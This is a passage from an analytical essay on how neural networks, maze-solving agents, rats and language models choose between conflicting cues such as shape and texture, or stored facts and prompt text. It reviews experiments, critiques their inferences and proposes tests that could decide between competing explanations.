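| Cues opposed | Dotted square or grating circle |
| Texture alone | Grating or dots over the whole image |
| Shape alone | Square or circle with uninformative texture |

All the networks were nearly perfect when the cues agreed. The networks mostly followed texture when the cues conflicted, and they did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Kayyam concludes that removing a cue and opposing it give the same answer once the images are controlled.

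The texture-alone and shape-alone conditions aren't evenly matched, though. Kayyam filled the whole image with texture to avoid revealing an outline, which gives the network more texture than any training image did. Kayyam objects to similar background texture in the standard conflict images.

### Whether 28-pixel images show an architectural bias

At this size, the shapes are hard to tell apart. If the object is 14 pixels wide, the square covers 196 pixels and the circle about 154, so they differ in only about 42 pixels, all near the corners. The texture covers the whole object, and a network can recognize it from almost any part. The experiment may therefore show only that a network learns the easier cue. To test this, Kayyam would have to vary the difficulty of each cue, for example by using larger shapes and fainter textures, and see whether the network still relies on texture.

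The comparison between networks is a bigger problem for Kayyam's claim that the bias comes from convolution, which processes small neighborhoods, and pooling, which discards exact positions. A multilayer perceptron, a simple network with neither operation and no built-in preference for nearby pixels, also did better with texture alone. Convolution may strengthen the preference in large networks, but it can't be necessary for the result with squares and circles.

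Kayyam's best evidence that architecture plays a role comes from a convolutional network with sparse activations, in which fewer units respond at once. Trained on the same images with the same objective, it followed shape more often. However, the improvement did not appear on textured versions of two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

Other comparisons suggest that architecture plays a modest role. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with local attention gave it a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the original. A network with recurrent connections, one of the changes Kayyam recommends, reached 36.7%. The paper also concludes that convolutional networks trained on images with conflicting cues learned to classify by shape at least as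 easily as by texture, so their architecture does not make reliance on texture unavoidable.

Kayyam works for BrainChip, which develops neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, processing for uses such as touch sensors, as described in its *Bringing Touch to the Edge*. BrainChip could benefit from the view that ordinary architectures have reached a limit. The argument may still be right, but this potential conflict of interest is a reason to want independent replication.

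### When the two methods must agree

We can use the invented classifier that adds up points to work out when removal and conflict give the same answer. Shape adds *s* points to the category it indicates, texture adds *t* points to the category it indicates, and background clutter adds *c* points to some other category. The classifier gets an ordinary image right if *s* + *t* is greater than *c*. For now, we assume that removal is complete and that the contributions stay the same in a conflict.

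| Cue that is enough by itself | Texture removed | Shape removed | Cues opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only texture (*t* > *c* > *s*) | Wrong | Right | Follows texture |
| Only shape (*s* > *c* > *t*) | Right | Wrong | Follows shape |
| Either one | Right | Right | Follows the larger contribution |
| Neither one | Wrong | Wrong | Follows neither cue |

Removing a cue and opposing it must give the same answer when exactly one cue is enough for a correct classification. When either cue is enough, as in the classifier with contributions of 1 and 4, removing either one causes no error, but the classifier still follows one of them when they conflict. When the classifier needs both cues, removing either one causes an error, and its answer under conflict matches neither cue, so the shape-bias score excludes that answer.

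So the two methods can't identify different cues on a single image, but they can over a set of images. Suppose that texture contributes 4, shape 3 and clutter 2 on 60 images, and that texture contributes 1, shape 3 and clutter 2 on another 40. Texture wins 60% of the conflicts. Removing texture still causes no errors, because shape outweighs clutter on every image, while removing shape causes errors on 40 images. The conflict test therefore favors texture and the removal test favors shape, though both results are correct.

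Averaging of this kind probably does not explain the real ResNet-50. Under the same assumptions, whenever the network answers with the texture's category on a conflict image, the texture cue is stronger than the clutter and the opposing shape combined, so it must also be enough when shape is absent. According to the figures in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, a ResNet-50 gives the texture's category in about 52% of all its answers to the standard conflict images. It should then get at least 52% right without shape, but its first choice was right only 36% of the time without local shape.

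The comparison is rough because the two tests used different photographs, but a gap this large suggests that at least one assumption fails. Style transfer may make texture stronger than it is in a photograph, as Burgert and colleagues argue, or shuffling may destroy useful texture along with shape. The network may also combine the cues in some way other than addition, so that it recognizes fur more easily on the outline of an animal. The two scores are not enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

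### Measuring global shape directly

Both methods infer the use of shape from what happens to texture. But a network that ignores texture might rely on a local detail, such as a distinctive eye, rather than global shape. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, tested sensitivity to global structure more directly. They made two scrambled versions of each of 2,400 ImageNet photographs, using an algorithm that preserves local patterns but not their arrangement. The task was to pick the odd one out of the three images. For a network, the researchers compared final-layer activations and counted the image least similar to the other two as its choice. Guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

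| Who took the test | Correct |
|---|---|
| Humans (32 people) | 85.5% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 69.4% |
| ResNet-50, stylized images only | 52.6% |
| ViT-B, trained to classify | 54.8% |
| ViT-B, trained to fill in hidden parts of images | 93.7% |

The ResNet-50 trained only on stylized images did worse on this test than the ordinary one, despite its high shape-bias score. When Wen and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected networks trained with stylized images, they often found small features, such as an owl's eye, that survive a change of style. Training a ResNet-50 to separate intact from scrambled images raised its score on the test to 98.6%, but its recognition of stylized images did not improve (26.1% before, 24.9% after). Resisting misleading texture and being sensitive to global structure are evidently different abilities.

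The test shows that information about the arrangement is present in the final layer, but not that the network uses it to name objects. The transformer with the highest score had not been trained to name objects. A network might also pick out the odd image by detecting traces of the scrambling algorithm, especially after training on scrambled images.

The paired images in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* come closer to measuring use, because the network has to name the animal. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues made 72 pairs covering nine kinds of animal. A network that ignored the arrangement of the shared patches would give both images the same answer and never get a pair right. ResNet-50 got 12 pairs right (16.7%), so it responds to the arrangement to some extent. If its successes on the two images of a pair were independent, that score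 would correspond to naming the animal correctly in about 41% of single images. The BagNets got between one and four pairs right.

Training made a large difference. Two vision transformers of the same size had almost equal accuracy on ImageNet (76% and 75%), but the one trained to classify got 24% of the pairs right and the one trained to match images with text got 78%. When Doshi and colleagues blocked attention between distant patches in the middle layers of another high-scoring transformer, its score dropped sharply, but blocking attention between nearby patches had little effect. This links correct naming to long-range connections more directly than the activations in Wen and colleagues' test do.

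The evidence on global shape mostly favors Kayyam's description of the ordinary ResNet-50. The network keeps 83% of its accuracy when large tiles are rearranged, and it does poorly when their arrangement is the only useful cue. But Burgert and colleagues' claim about local shape could also be true. The remaining disagreement is whether the network depends more on contour fragments or on surface patterns of about the same size.

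### What would decide between them

Researchers would need to alter contour fragments and surface patterns separately, within regions of about 30 pixels, to settle that question. They could make one version of a photograph that keeps an eye or a beak but replaces the fur or feathers with another pattern, and a second that keeps the surface pattern but bends or breaks the small contours. The two alterations should damage the image equally by several independent measures, and a BagNet, which cannot use global shape, should serve as a control.

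If breaking the contours consistently lowered ResNet-50's accuracy more than replacing the surface did, Burgert and colleagues would be right about what the network depends on, even if it still classified every conflict image by texture. If replacing the surface lowered accuracy more, their result would probably be due to how harsh shuffling is. Conflict images made from the same photographs, with texture confined to the object, would show whether the cue the network classifies by is also the one whose removal lowers accuracy more.

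To test Kayyam's claim that convolutional networks need a new architecture, researchers could train a convolutional network and a vision transformer on the same images and text, then compare them on the paired animals. If the convolutional network matched the transformer, the claim would be wrong. If it stayed near ResNet-50's 17% across many kinds of training, while transformers with the same training reached 78%, the results would support the claim in a way that tests on squares and circles at 28 pixels can't.

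## The view that a network holds several cues and the context selects among them

Kayyam disagrees with Burgert and colleagues about which cue a ResNet-50 depends on, but both look for a cue that the network depends on in general. Restle's conclusion about rats in mazes suggests that a network may instead have learned several cues, and that other features of the input, such as the layout of a maze or the wording of a question, may determine which one the output follows. On this view, we can say which cue a network uses only for a specified input.

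Split results, in which a network follows each cue about half the time, can arise in several ways, and only some of them involve selection by context. The view is most attractive for these results because neither cue clearly dominates.

### What a 50% score can mean

Suppose an agent runs through 100 mazes once each. In every maze, the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate at a fork. The agent reaches the cheese in 50 of the mazes. Four different agents could produce this score.

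| How the agent chooses | 20 runs in the same maze | Cheese moved closer | Paths swap sides at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | About 10 runs to the cheese in every maze | No change | No change |
| Cheese if it is within ten steps, otherwise the corner | 20 in half the mazes, 0 in the others | Jumps from 0 to 20 at ten steps | No change |
| Weighs cheese against corner, which are nearly equal | A little above or below 10, depending on the maze | Rises gradually | No change |
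| Always turns left | 20 in half the mazes, 0 in the others | No change | 20 becomes 0 and 0 becomes 20 |

One run per maze cannot distinguish any of these agents from the others. Repeating the runs shows that the second and fourth agents behave consistently, but it doesn't show that the fourth responds to neither the cheese nor the corner. To show that, the experimenter has to change the strength of a cue or the direction of the turn. Repetition also does little to distinguish the first agent from the third, which looks random until the cheese moves.

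An ordinary image classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, so experimenters can examine the probabilities it assigns instead of running it again. Gavrikov and colleagues did this for three models that answer questions about images. On a typical conflict image, each model assigned almost all of the probability to one option. A shape bias near 60% therefore meant that the models followed shape on some images and texture on others, with high confidence in both cases, rather than splitting their confidence between the two on every image.

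A model that weighs both cues will still give near-certain answers if the weights are large, so such answers don't prove that the model ignored the losing cue. The second-ranked answer is more informative, because a model that simply added up the evidence should usually rank the losing cue second. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, one of the three models, the shape and the texture were the top two options for only 17.7% of the images. Choosing the second option at random from the other 15 would give about 7%, so the losing cue seems to have had a small effect.

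### Weighing two cues or switching between them

The agent with the ten-step rule is easy to identify because its choice depends on a single distance. Identifying the behavior is harder when the context is something other than the strength of a cue, such as the wording of a question. The context might change how much each cue counts, or it might push every answer toward one side without changing how much the cues count.

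A logistic curve makes the difference precise. It converts a balance of evidence, *z*, into a probability:

probability of following shape = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A balance of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Negative balances of the same size give the same probabilities for texture. Statisticians call *z* the log odds.

Let *s* and *t* be the strengths of shape and texture in a conflict image. Let *c* be the context, with a value of +1 if the question mentions outlines and −1 if it mentions surfaces. Here are two invented networks:

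fixed weights: *z* = *s* − *t* + 2*c*

switching: *z* = *s* − *t* + *c*(*s* + *t*)

In the first network, both cues always count equally, and the question shifts the balance between them by a constant amount. In the second, the balance is 2*s* when the question mentions outlines and −2*t* when it mentions surfaces, so only one cue counts at a time. The table shows how often each network follows shape.

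| Strength of shape and texture | Question about | Fixed weights | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Outlines | 88% | 88% |
| 1 and 1 | Surfaces | 12% | 12% |
| 2 and 1 | Outlines | 95% | 98% |
| 2 and 1 | Surfaces | 27% | 12% |
| 1 and 2 | Outlines | 73% | 88% |
| 1 and 2 | Surfaces | 5% | 2% |

With both strengths at 1, the two networks behave identically. Each averages 50% over the two questions, and each seems to change cues when the question changes. Their behavior differs only when the experimenter varies the strengths. Doubling the strength of shape under the question about surfaces raises the first network's score from 12% to 27% but doesn't change the second network's score.

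With enough data of this kind, a regression can estimate how much each cue affects the output in each context. The products *c* × *s* and *c* × *t* are *interaction terms*, which let a cue's effect depend on the context. Their coefficients are 0 in the first network and 1 in the second.

Comparing percentages directly across contexts can be misleading. In the network with fixed weights, doubling shape adds 7 points under one question and 15 under the other, though shape has the same weight in both cases, because the curve is flatter near 0% and 100%. An effect may seem to vanish in one context only because the percentage there is already near one of those limits.

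### A maze agent with a split record

The most thorough study of a split result is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which examines one of the cheese-seeking agents trained by Langosco and colleagues. In this agent's training mazes, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 region at the upper right. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner did not fork, and those with the cheese still in the training region, which left 5,239.

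The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. Some of the other runs ended at neither the cheese nor the corner, so the remaining 28.6% is not an exact measure of how often the agent chose the corner.

To test whether the maze determined the outcome, Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 80% of the mazes and used it to predict the outcomes in the rest, repeating this ten times. From eleven measurements, they chose three with stable effects: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of the three was larger.

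| Distances used for the prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always predict that the agent reaches the cheese) | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| All except cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| All except steps from fork to cheese | 81.9% |
| All except straight line from fork to cheese | 81.7% |

Using the three distances eliminates more than a third of the wrong predictions, so the agent was not choosing at random in every maze. Mini and colleagues conclude that it has several goals and that which one it pursues depends on the maze. The strongest predictor by far is the distance between the cheese and the corner. When that distance is small, the two goals lie in roughly the same direction, and the cues barely conflict.

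The agent can't walk through walls, so if it were only trying to reach the cheese quickly, its choice would depend on the number of steps to the cheese and not on the straight-line distance from the fork. Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance still predicted the outcome after they controlled for steps, and they infer that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the pursuit of it.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Leaving out the straight-line distance from the fork lowers accuracy by only 0.7 points, and Mini and colleagues say they are more cautious about it than about the number of steps. Their table for an earlier regression with six distances lists its coefficient as positive, which would mean the agent preferred cheese that was farther away. That may be a misprint, since they describe the sign as stable in the text. They also repeated the analysis on 13 agents trained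 with regions of different sizes, using about 550 mazes each. The coefficients for the other two distances were negative in all 13 agents, while the coefficient for this one was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one.

One run per maze is not enough to tell why 17.6% of the predictions were wrong. The agent's network assigns a probability to each move, so in some mazes the agent's choice may vary between runs. In others, it may respond consistently to something the researchers did not measure. Running the agent twenty times in each of a few hundred mazes would distinguish these two explanations.

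### The cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues then searched the network's internal activations for information about the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16×16 grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze. The researchers inspected these grids and found 11 channels with high values at the location of the cheese. When the cheese moved, the high values moved with it.

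To test whether the agent's behavior depends on these channels, the researchers ran the agent in one maze while replacing the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels affect behavior by marking where the cheese is, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should barely change what the agent does, while activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should send the agent to that location.

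Across 200 mazes, replacements with the cheese in a different place changed the agent's most probable move at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the decision mostly through the cheese's location, though the 11% shows that they also carry some other information.

A second measurement is less impressive. It averages the change in the probabilities of the agent's moves over every open square in 30 mazes.

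| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these effects are weaker than they should be if the 11 channels responded only to the cheese. Averaging over all squares may also hide large changes at a few forks, which are the squares that matter.

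They could also steer the agent by editing the network's activations. Raising a single number in one of the 11 channels, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, often drew the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner, much as the agent sometimes ignores real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

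Another experiment bears more directly on whether the agent holds two cues at once. The researchers recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from the activations as the agent ran. In most of the mazes they examined, the agent then behaved as if the cheese were invisible. Adding a similar vector for the corner made the agent more likely to head there. Applying both changes together produced both effects, and the researchers were surprised that the changes didn't interfere with each other.

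The reverse operations failed, however. Adding the cheese vector did not make the agent more likely to go to the cheese, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it less likely to go to the corner. A simple explanation for the cheese result is that the agent can already see the cheese, so marking it again adds nothing. The corner result is harder to explain, but it suggests that the vector captures only part of what draws the agent there.

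### A losing strategy that came back

An experiment with rats shows more clearly that a learner can retain a cue that has stopped driving its behavior. Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, trained rats in a cross-shaped maze four times a day for 14 days. As in Blodgett and McCutchan's experiment, the rats could learn either the place or the turn. On days 8 and 16, the researchers started each rat from the arm opposite its usual one and recorded whether it went to the old place or made the old turn.

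Three minutes before each test, the rats received an injection into one of two brain regions, the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus. Some received lidocaine, an anesthetic that temporarily silences the region, and others received salt water.

| Injection | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Place | Turn |
| Lidocaine, hippocampus | No preference | Turn |
| Lidocaine, caudate nucleus | Place | Place |

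By day 16, the rats given salt water had switched from going to the learned place to making the learned turn. When the researchers silenced the caudate nucleus that day, the rats went to the old place again, so they had still remembered it while they were choosing the turn. An ordinary conflict test would wrongly suggest that the turn had replaced the place.

In the other half of the experiment, rats with the hippocampus silenced on day 8 showed no preference as a group. Packard and McGaugh interpret this as a block on place learning before the habit of turning had developed. If they are right, neither cue was in control, and a score near 50% does not always mean that two cues are in balance.

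Packard (1999), in *Glutamate infused posttraining into the hippocampus or caudate-putamen*, used the same kind of maze to test whether infusing glutamate into one region or the other after training would make rats favor place or turn. He reports that the infusions strengthened the two kinds of learning differently.

The amount of training is not a context in the sense of the invented networks, because it changes the animal as well as the situation. But according to *Place vs. Response Learning*, emotional arousal and the landmarks in the room also affect which strategy a rat uses. The lidocaine experiment shows that two strategies can coexist, but not how the brain chooses between them when neither is silenced.

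### Stored facts against supplied text

A language model can answer a question from facts it learned in training or from text in the prompt. These sources usually agree, but a researcher can make them conflict by adding a false sentence to the prompt, such as "The capital of Poland is London." If the model is asked for the capital and answers Warsaw, it has followed the stored fact, and if it answers London, it has followed the text. Unlike shape and texture, a stored fact is not a property of the input, so it is not a cue in quite the same sense, but the test works the same way.

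Early studies of these conflicts disagreed. A 2021 study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that models kept to their stored answer about 47% of the time, while Jian Xie and colleagues later found that models followed the text about 96% of the time. The difference may be due to how each group made its texts. Longpre's group swapped one name in an existing passage, which could leave the rest of the passage inconsistent with the new name, while Xie's group used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

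Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, showed how far such results depend on details of the prompt. They tested 31 models on 47,299 prompts about the capitals of 218 countries, plus smaller sets about authors, athletes, companies and languages. They kept the false sentence and changed only the form of the question. One version was a question with a space for the answer, and another was a sentence to complete, beginning "Of course, the capital of". In one model, Qwen3-14B, this changed the rate of stored answers by 95 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 80.)

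Irrelevant text also changed how often models followed the false sentence. When the researchers inserted a passage about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, the rate for Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, rose from 29% to 93%, even though the passage moved the sentence farther from the question. In other model families, the same kind of passage lowered the rate by as much as 39 percentage points. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and text is "not a stable, model-level property".

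They also tested each model without any conflict, which changed how they interpreted some of the results. The smaller models almost never gave the correct answer to questions about who wrote a book, but they got 0% right even without the false sentence. They had never learned the answers, so this result doesn't show a preference for the supplied text. For capitals and official languages, most models could answer correctly without the false sentence, so adding it did create a conflict with what they had learned.

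The clearest evidence that a model has both answers available is that instructions can change which one it gives. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, a false sentence and told them either to rely only on the document or to use their own knowledge. The models followed the false sentence nearly 100% of the time under the first instruction and between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, under the second. A model that had lost the stored fact, or could not process the text, could not change its answer like this.

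Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found, however, that a passage can strongly affect a model's answers even when the model has been told to ignore it. They told GPT-5.2 to answer multiple-choice questions from its own knowledge and gave it a passage as a distraction. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with what it had learned, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it with something absurd, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. The opposite instruction was also only partly effective. When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate with an absurd passage than with one that matched its stored knowledge.

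### Prompts that change which visual cue wins

Vision-language models make it possible to test how instructions affect the use of shape and texture. Gavrikov and colleagues asked such models to identify either the shape or the texture in the standard conflict images. They also had a second language model search for prompts that raised or lowered shape bias, telling it the shape bias and accuracy after each attempt.

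Prompts moved InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias between 49% and 72% with little change in accuracy. Prompts that asked for texture generally had more effect than prompts that asked for shape, which often gave about the same result as a neutral question. Synonyms of "texture" and "shape" also shifted the score to some degree, so the effect doesn't depend on those two words. The search for prompts used the same images as the final test, so its results show what is possible on those images and may overstate the prompts' effect on others.

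The effect is limited. Even with the most successful texture prompt, about half of InternVL's answers that matched either cue matched the shape. Similarly, human volunteers whom Geirhos and colleagues told to ignore shape still had a shape bias of about 70%.

Gavrikov and colleagues also built a new conflict between coarse and fine detail by combining the low spatial frequencies of one photograph with the high spatial frequencies of another. Prompts had much less effect on these images. InternVL followed the coarse detail in 34.5% of its matching answers with a neutral prompt, and the search could move this share only between 32.9% and 38.6%.

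Comparing the full models with their vision encoders alone helps locate where the choice between cues happens. Most of these models pass an image through a vision encoder and give the result to a language model. The full model's shape bias differed from its encoder's by −9.5 to +7.4 points, and the two made errors on partly different images. The encoder must therefore pass on some information about both cues, and the language model helps determine which one the answer is based on.

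### One fixed rule for all of it

These results show that context can change which source or cue a network follows, sometimes drastically. But they don't prove that the context selects anything. Perhaps each cue has a constant weight, the network follows the stronger side, and context only changes the strengths or adds a constant push, as in the first of the two invented networks.

The claim that a trained network always applies the same rule is trivially true in one sense, because its parameters don't change from one input to the next. It is informative only if it specifies the rule's form. The version worth testing is that the log odds are a sum of the cues' strengths, each multiplied by a constant, plus a constant for the context. Brown and Young found that one score per object predicts most of an agent's choices, which shows that simple rules of this kind can work well. In CoinRun, where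 the actor and the critic follow different cues, each output would need its own rule.

The maze results of Mini and colleagues fit the skeptic's reading. Their regression has this form, with no interaction terms, and it reaches 82.4% accuracy. A nearby cheese is a stronger cue than a distant one, so "the maze selects the goal" may be another way to describe the stronger cue determining the behavior. The experiments on the channels show that the network represents the location of the cheese and that this representation affects the agent's moves, but a network that gave each cue a fixed weight would need such a representation too.

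Jeripity Venkata's data appear to show an interaction between how well known a fact is and whether the model has already given its own answer. When the models saw only the false sentence, they almost always followed it, and for four of the five, the true fact's popularity, measured by Wikipedia visits, made little difference. When a model had given its own answer before seeing the false sentence, it resisted more for well-known facts. Jeripity Venkata concludes that these are different regimes, governed by different variables.

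But the four models followed the lone sentence 94% to 100% of the time, where the curve is nearly flat, so an effect of popularity would be hard to detect. Only Llama 4 Maverick's rate had room to vary. Its figures are how often it followed the false sentence, with the log odds in brackets.

| Situation | Obscure facts | Well-known facts | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sentence only | 94.7% (2.9) | 72.0% (0.9) | −1.9 |
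| After giving its own answer | 84.6% (1.7) | 53.8% (0.2) | −1.6 |

On this scale, popularity mattered about equally in both situations. Giving its own answer first seems to have pushed Llama toward the stored fact by a roughly constant amount, as expected under a fixed rule. The remaining difference of about 0.4 could be due to chance, given 150 facts in each group. The comparison is rough, and Jeripity Venkata warns that some of the false answers were implausible, which may have distorted the effect of popularity. Still, there is no clear interaction in the results for Llama, the only model that could have shown one.

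The results of Sun and colleagues are harder for the skeptic to explain. When GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the passage, plausible passages misled it far more than absurd ones. If plausibility had a constant weight, plausible passages should also have helped when the model was told to rely on the passage. Sun and colleagues found no strong tendency of this kind across their models, although GPT-5.2 had room to show one, since its accuracy with absurd passages was at most about 69%. This pattern is what we would expect if the weight of plausibility depended on the instruction, but it is not conclusive. The plausible passages came from existing datasets and a language model wrote the absurd ones, so the two kinds may differ in other ways.

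An experiment to exclude the fixed rule would vary the strength of each cue separately from the context and keep the results away from 0% and 100%. For the maze agent, researchers could build mazes in which the three distances vary independently, run the agent 20 times in each, and test whether interaction terms improve predictions for new mazes. A small improvement would be weak evidence, because it might only mean that the true choice curve isn't logistic. The evidence would be much stronger if moving the cheese closer made the agent more likely to go to it in one kind of maze and less likely in another, because no choice curve could reconcile that with a constant weight.

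For language models, researchers could vary the wording of the question, the popularity of the fact and the plausibility of the text in every combination, using the same passages under each wording. If a new wording shifted all the log odds by the same amount, however large, the results would still fit the fixed rule. If the fact's popularity affected the answers under one wording but not another, and both sets of answers were near the middle of the scale, the wording would be changing how much weight the model gives the stored fact.

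## How training decides which cue wins

Most conflict tests use an already trained network, often one trained on ImageNet, where nobody controlled how well shape or texture predicted the labels. These tests can show which cue wins but not why. To find out why, researchers have built training data in which they control the strength and reliability of each cue, then compared networks trained differently.

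### A cue with twice the amplitude

The contributions of 1 and 4 in the invented classifier have exactly the ratio that gradient descent produces in a very simple case. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly changes each weight by a small amount in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose the right answer *y* is +1 for a cat and −1 for an elephant. The shape cue always has the value *y* and the texture cue always has the value 2*y*. Both predict the label perfectly, but texture has twice the amplitude. A linear classifier multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results:

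output = *u* × shape + *v* × texture

A positive output means "cat". Both weights start at 0, and each update changes a weight by

change = learning rate × (*y* − output) × value of the cue

The error, *y* − output, is the same for both weights, but the texture value is twice the shape value, so the texture weight grows twice as fast. Each cue contributes its weight times its value, so texture contributes four times as much as shape. In general, a cue with *a* times the amplitude gets *a* times the weight and contributes *a*² times as much. The table shows the classifier's output for a cat as training proceeds with a learning rate of 0.1.

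| Updates | Shape weight | Texture weight | Shape's contribution | Texture's contribution | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.7 | 0.875 |
| Many | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

Learning stops there because no error is left. Weights of 1 and 0, which use only shape, would fit the data just as well, but gradient descent can't reach them when both start at zero because every update changes the two weights in the same proportion.

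One factor of 2 in the result comes from training and the other from the test image. Halving the texture's amplitude in the conflict images makes the two cues equally strong there, but texture still contributes 0.4 and shape 0.2. Halving it again produces a tie. The outcome of a conflict therefore depends on the cues' strength in both training and the test.

Real networks break most of these assumptions. They start from random or pretrained weights, and an initial imbalance can survive training. They have several layers, so growth in one layer can speed up growth in another and widen one cue's early lead. Texture is a pattern across many pixels that varies from image to image, so it has no single amplitude. Cues in real data rarely agree perfectly, and their effects may not be additive. But the calculation shows that a strong preference can arise between two cues that predict the label equally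 well.

### Easy cues and reliable cues

In a deep network, the closest equivalent of amplitude may be how easily the network can extract a cue. Hermann and Lampinen measured this by recovering color, shape and texture from the activations of untrained networks. Color was the easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. The order stayed the same when they trained networks on images in which two cues perfectly predicted the label. Training sometimes made the weaker cue harder to recover.

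A second experiment by Hermann and Lampinen tested which cue a network uses, not just which one is recoverable. Each input was a string of 32 binary digits. The first 16 contained an easy cue that could be read from a weighted sum of the digits. The other 16 contained a hard cue that depended on combinations of digits, such as whether exactly one of two digits is 1, so no single digit was informative. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy cue did.

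The network was able to learn the hard cue, since it used that cue when the easy one was unreliable. But when the easy cue matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard cue, even though the hard cue was right more often. The researchers measured reliance by making one cue random and checking how well the network did with the other, so the result shows how sensitive the network was to each cue, not which one it would follow when they conflict.

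Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated the two influences more systematically. They define a cue's *predictivity* as the share of training examples in which it indicates the right label, and its *availability* as whatever makes a network use it more than its predictivity justifies. They generated inputs from two noisy cues. One cue always had a predictivity of 90%, while the other was equally or less predictive but had a larger amplitude. They tested the trained network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two cues, including many conflicts, and compared its answers with those of a statistically optimal classifier.

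When the cues were equally predictive, the networks favored the one with the larger amplitude. They favored the larger-amplitude cue even when it was less predictive, if the difference in amplitude was large enough. The bias was greater in deeper networks and in networks with nonlinear units, and linear networks were relatively unbiased.

The result for linear networks differs from the *a*² calculation because the training data were different. Noisy cues sometimes disagree in training, so one particular pair of weights fits the data best. A linear classifier can make the same best predictions at any amplitude, because it can halve the weight on a cue that is twice as large. With two perfect cues, many pairs of weights fit equally well, and the pair that training finds can depend on the amplitudes. Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks are unbiased, in the sense that rescaling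 either cue has the same effect on how closely the new predictions match the old ones. The solution in their proof still gives each cue a weight proportional to its amplitude.

For a network with one layer of nonlinear units, they derive an approximate rule for the trade-off. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger value of

amplitude × μ

where μ is the distance from the midpoint between the two classes to the average of either class, measured in units of the cue's noise. A cue with 90% predictivity has a μ of 1.28, and one with 80% has a μ of 0.84. By this rule, the less predictive cue would overtake the other once its amplitude was about 1.5 times as large. The derivation assumes very little noise, so the 1.5 is only an illustration, but it shows how a modest advantage in strength might outweigh a clear disadvantage in reliability.

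The same trade-off appeared in photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The bird indicated the right label in 99% of the training images, and Hermann and colleagues varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Accuracy on these conflict images improved when the researchers enlarged the birds, blanked out parts of the background or removed its color in both the training and test images. They trained at least 500 networks for each kind of change.

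### Size, noise and frequency

One simple candidate measure of a cue's amplitude in an image is the number of pixels it covers. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* reports a test of this with ten cues: three shapes, three textures and four colors (shown as circles). Max and Stuart Wolff paired the cues on a black background to make 45 classes, then divided the classes into nine sets of five so that each cue appeared once in each set. They trained a ResNet-18 on each set, showed it all 45 combinations, and counted how often it chose the class containing each cue.

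The more pixels a cue covered, the more often it won. When the Wolffs swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest cues, the ranking reversed. Cues of similar size did about equally well whether they were colors, shapes or textures. The network chose a circle less often when its hue varied from image to image or when it was missing from some of the training images. Shifting the blue circle's color toward the green circle's made both less successful.

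This suggests that ResNet-18 has no general preference for color, shape or texture, at least among these ten simple cues. But the Wolffs also report that they could make the network prefer any type of cue by enlarging it in the test images, without retraining. To isolate the effect of training, one could train one group of networks with a large circle and another with a small one, then test both groups with circles of the same size.

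Frequency matters too. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyze a linear network whose training examples fall into groups, such as a large group in which an easy cue predicts the label and a small one in which it doesn't. When the average examples of the groups point in unrelated directions, the weight that training gives to a group's direction has the size

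weight = *pm* / (*V* + *pm*²)

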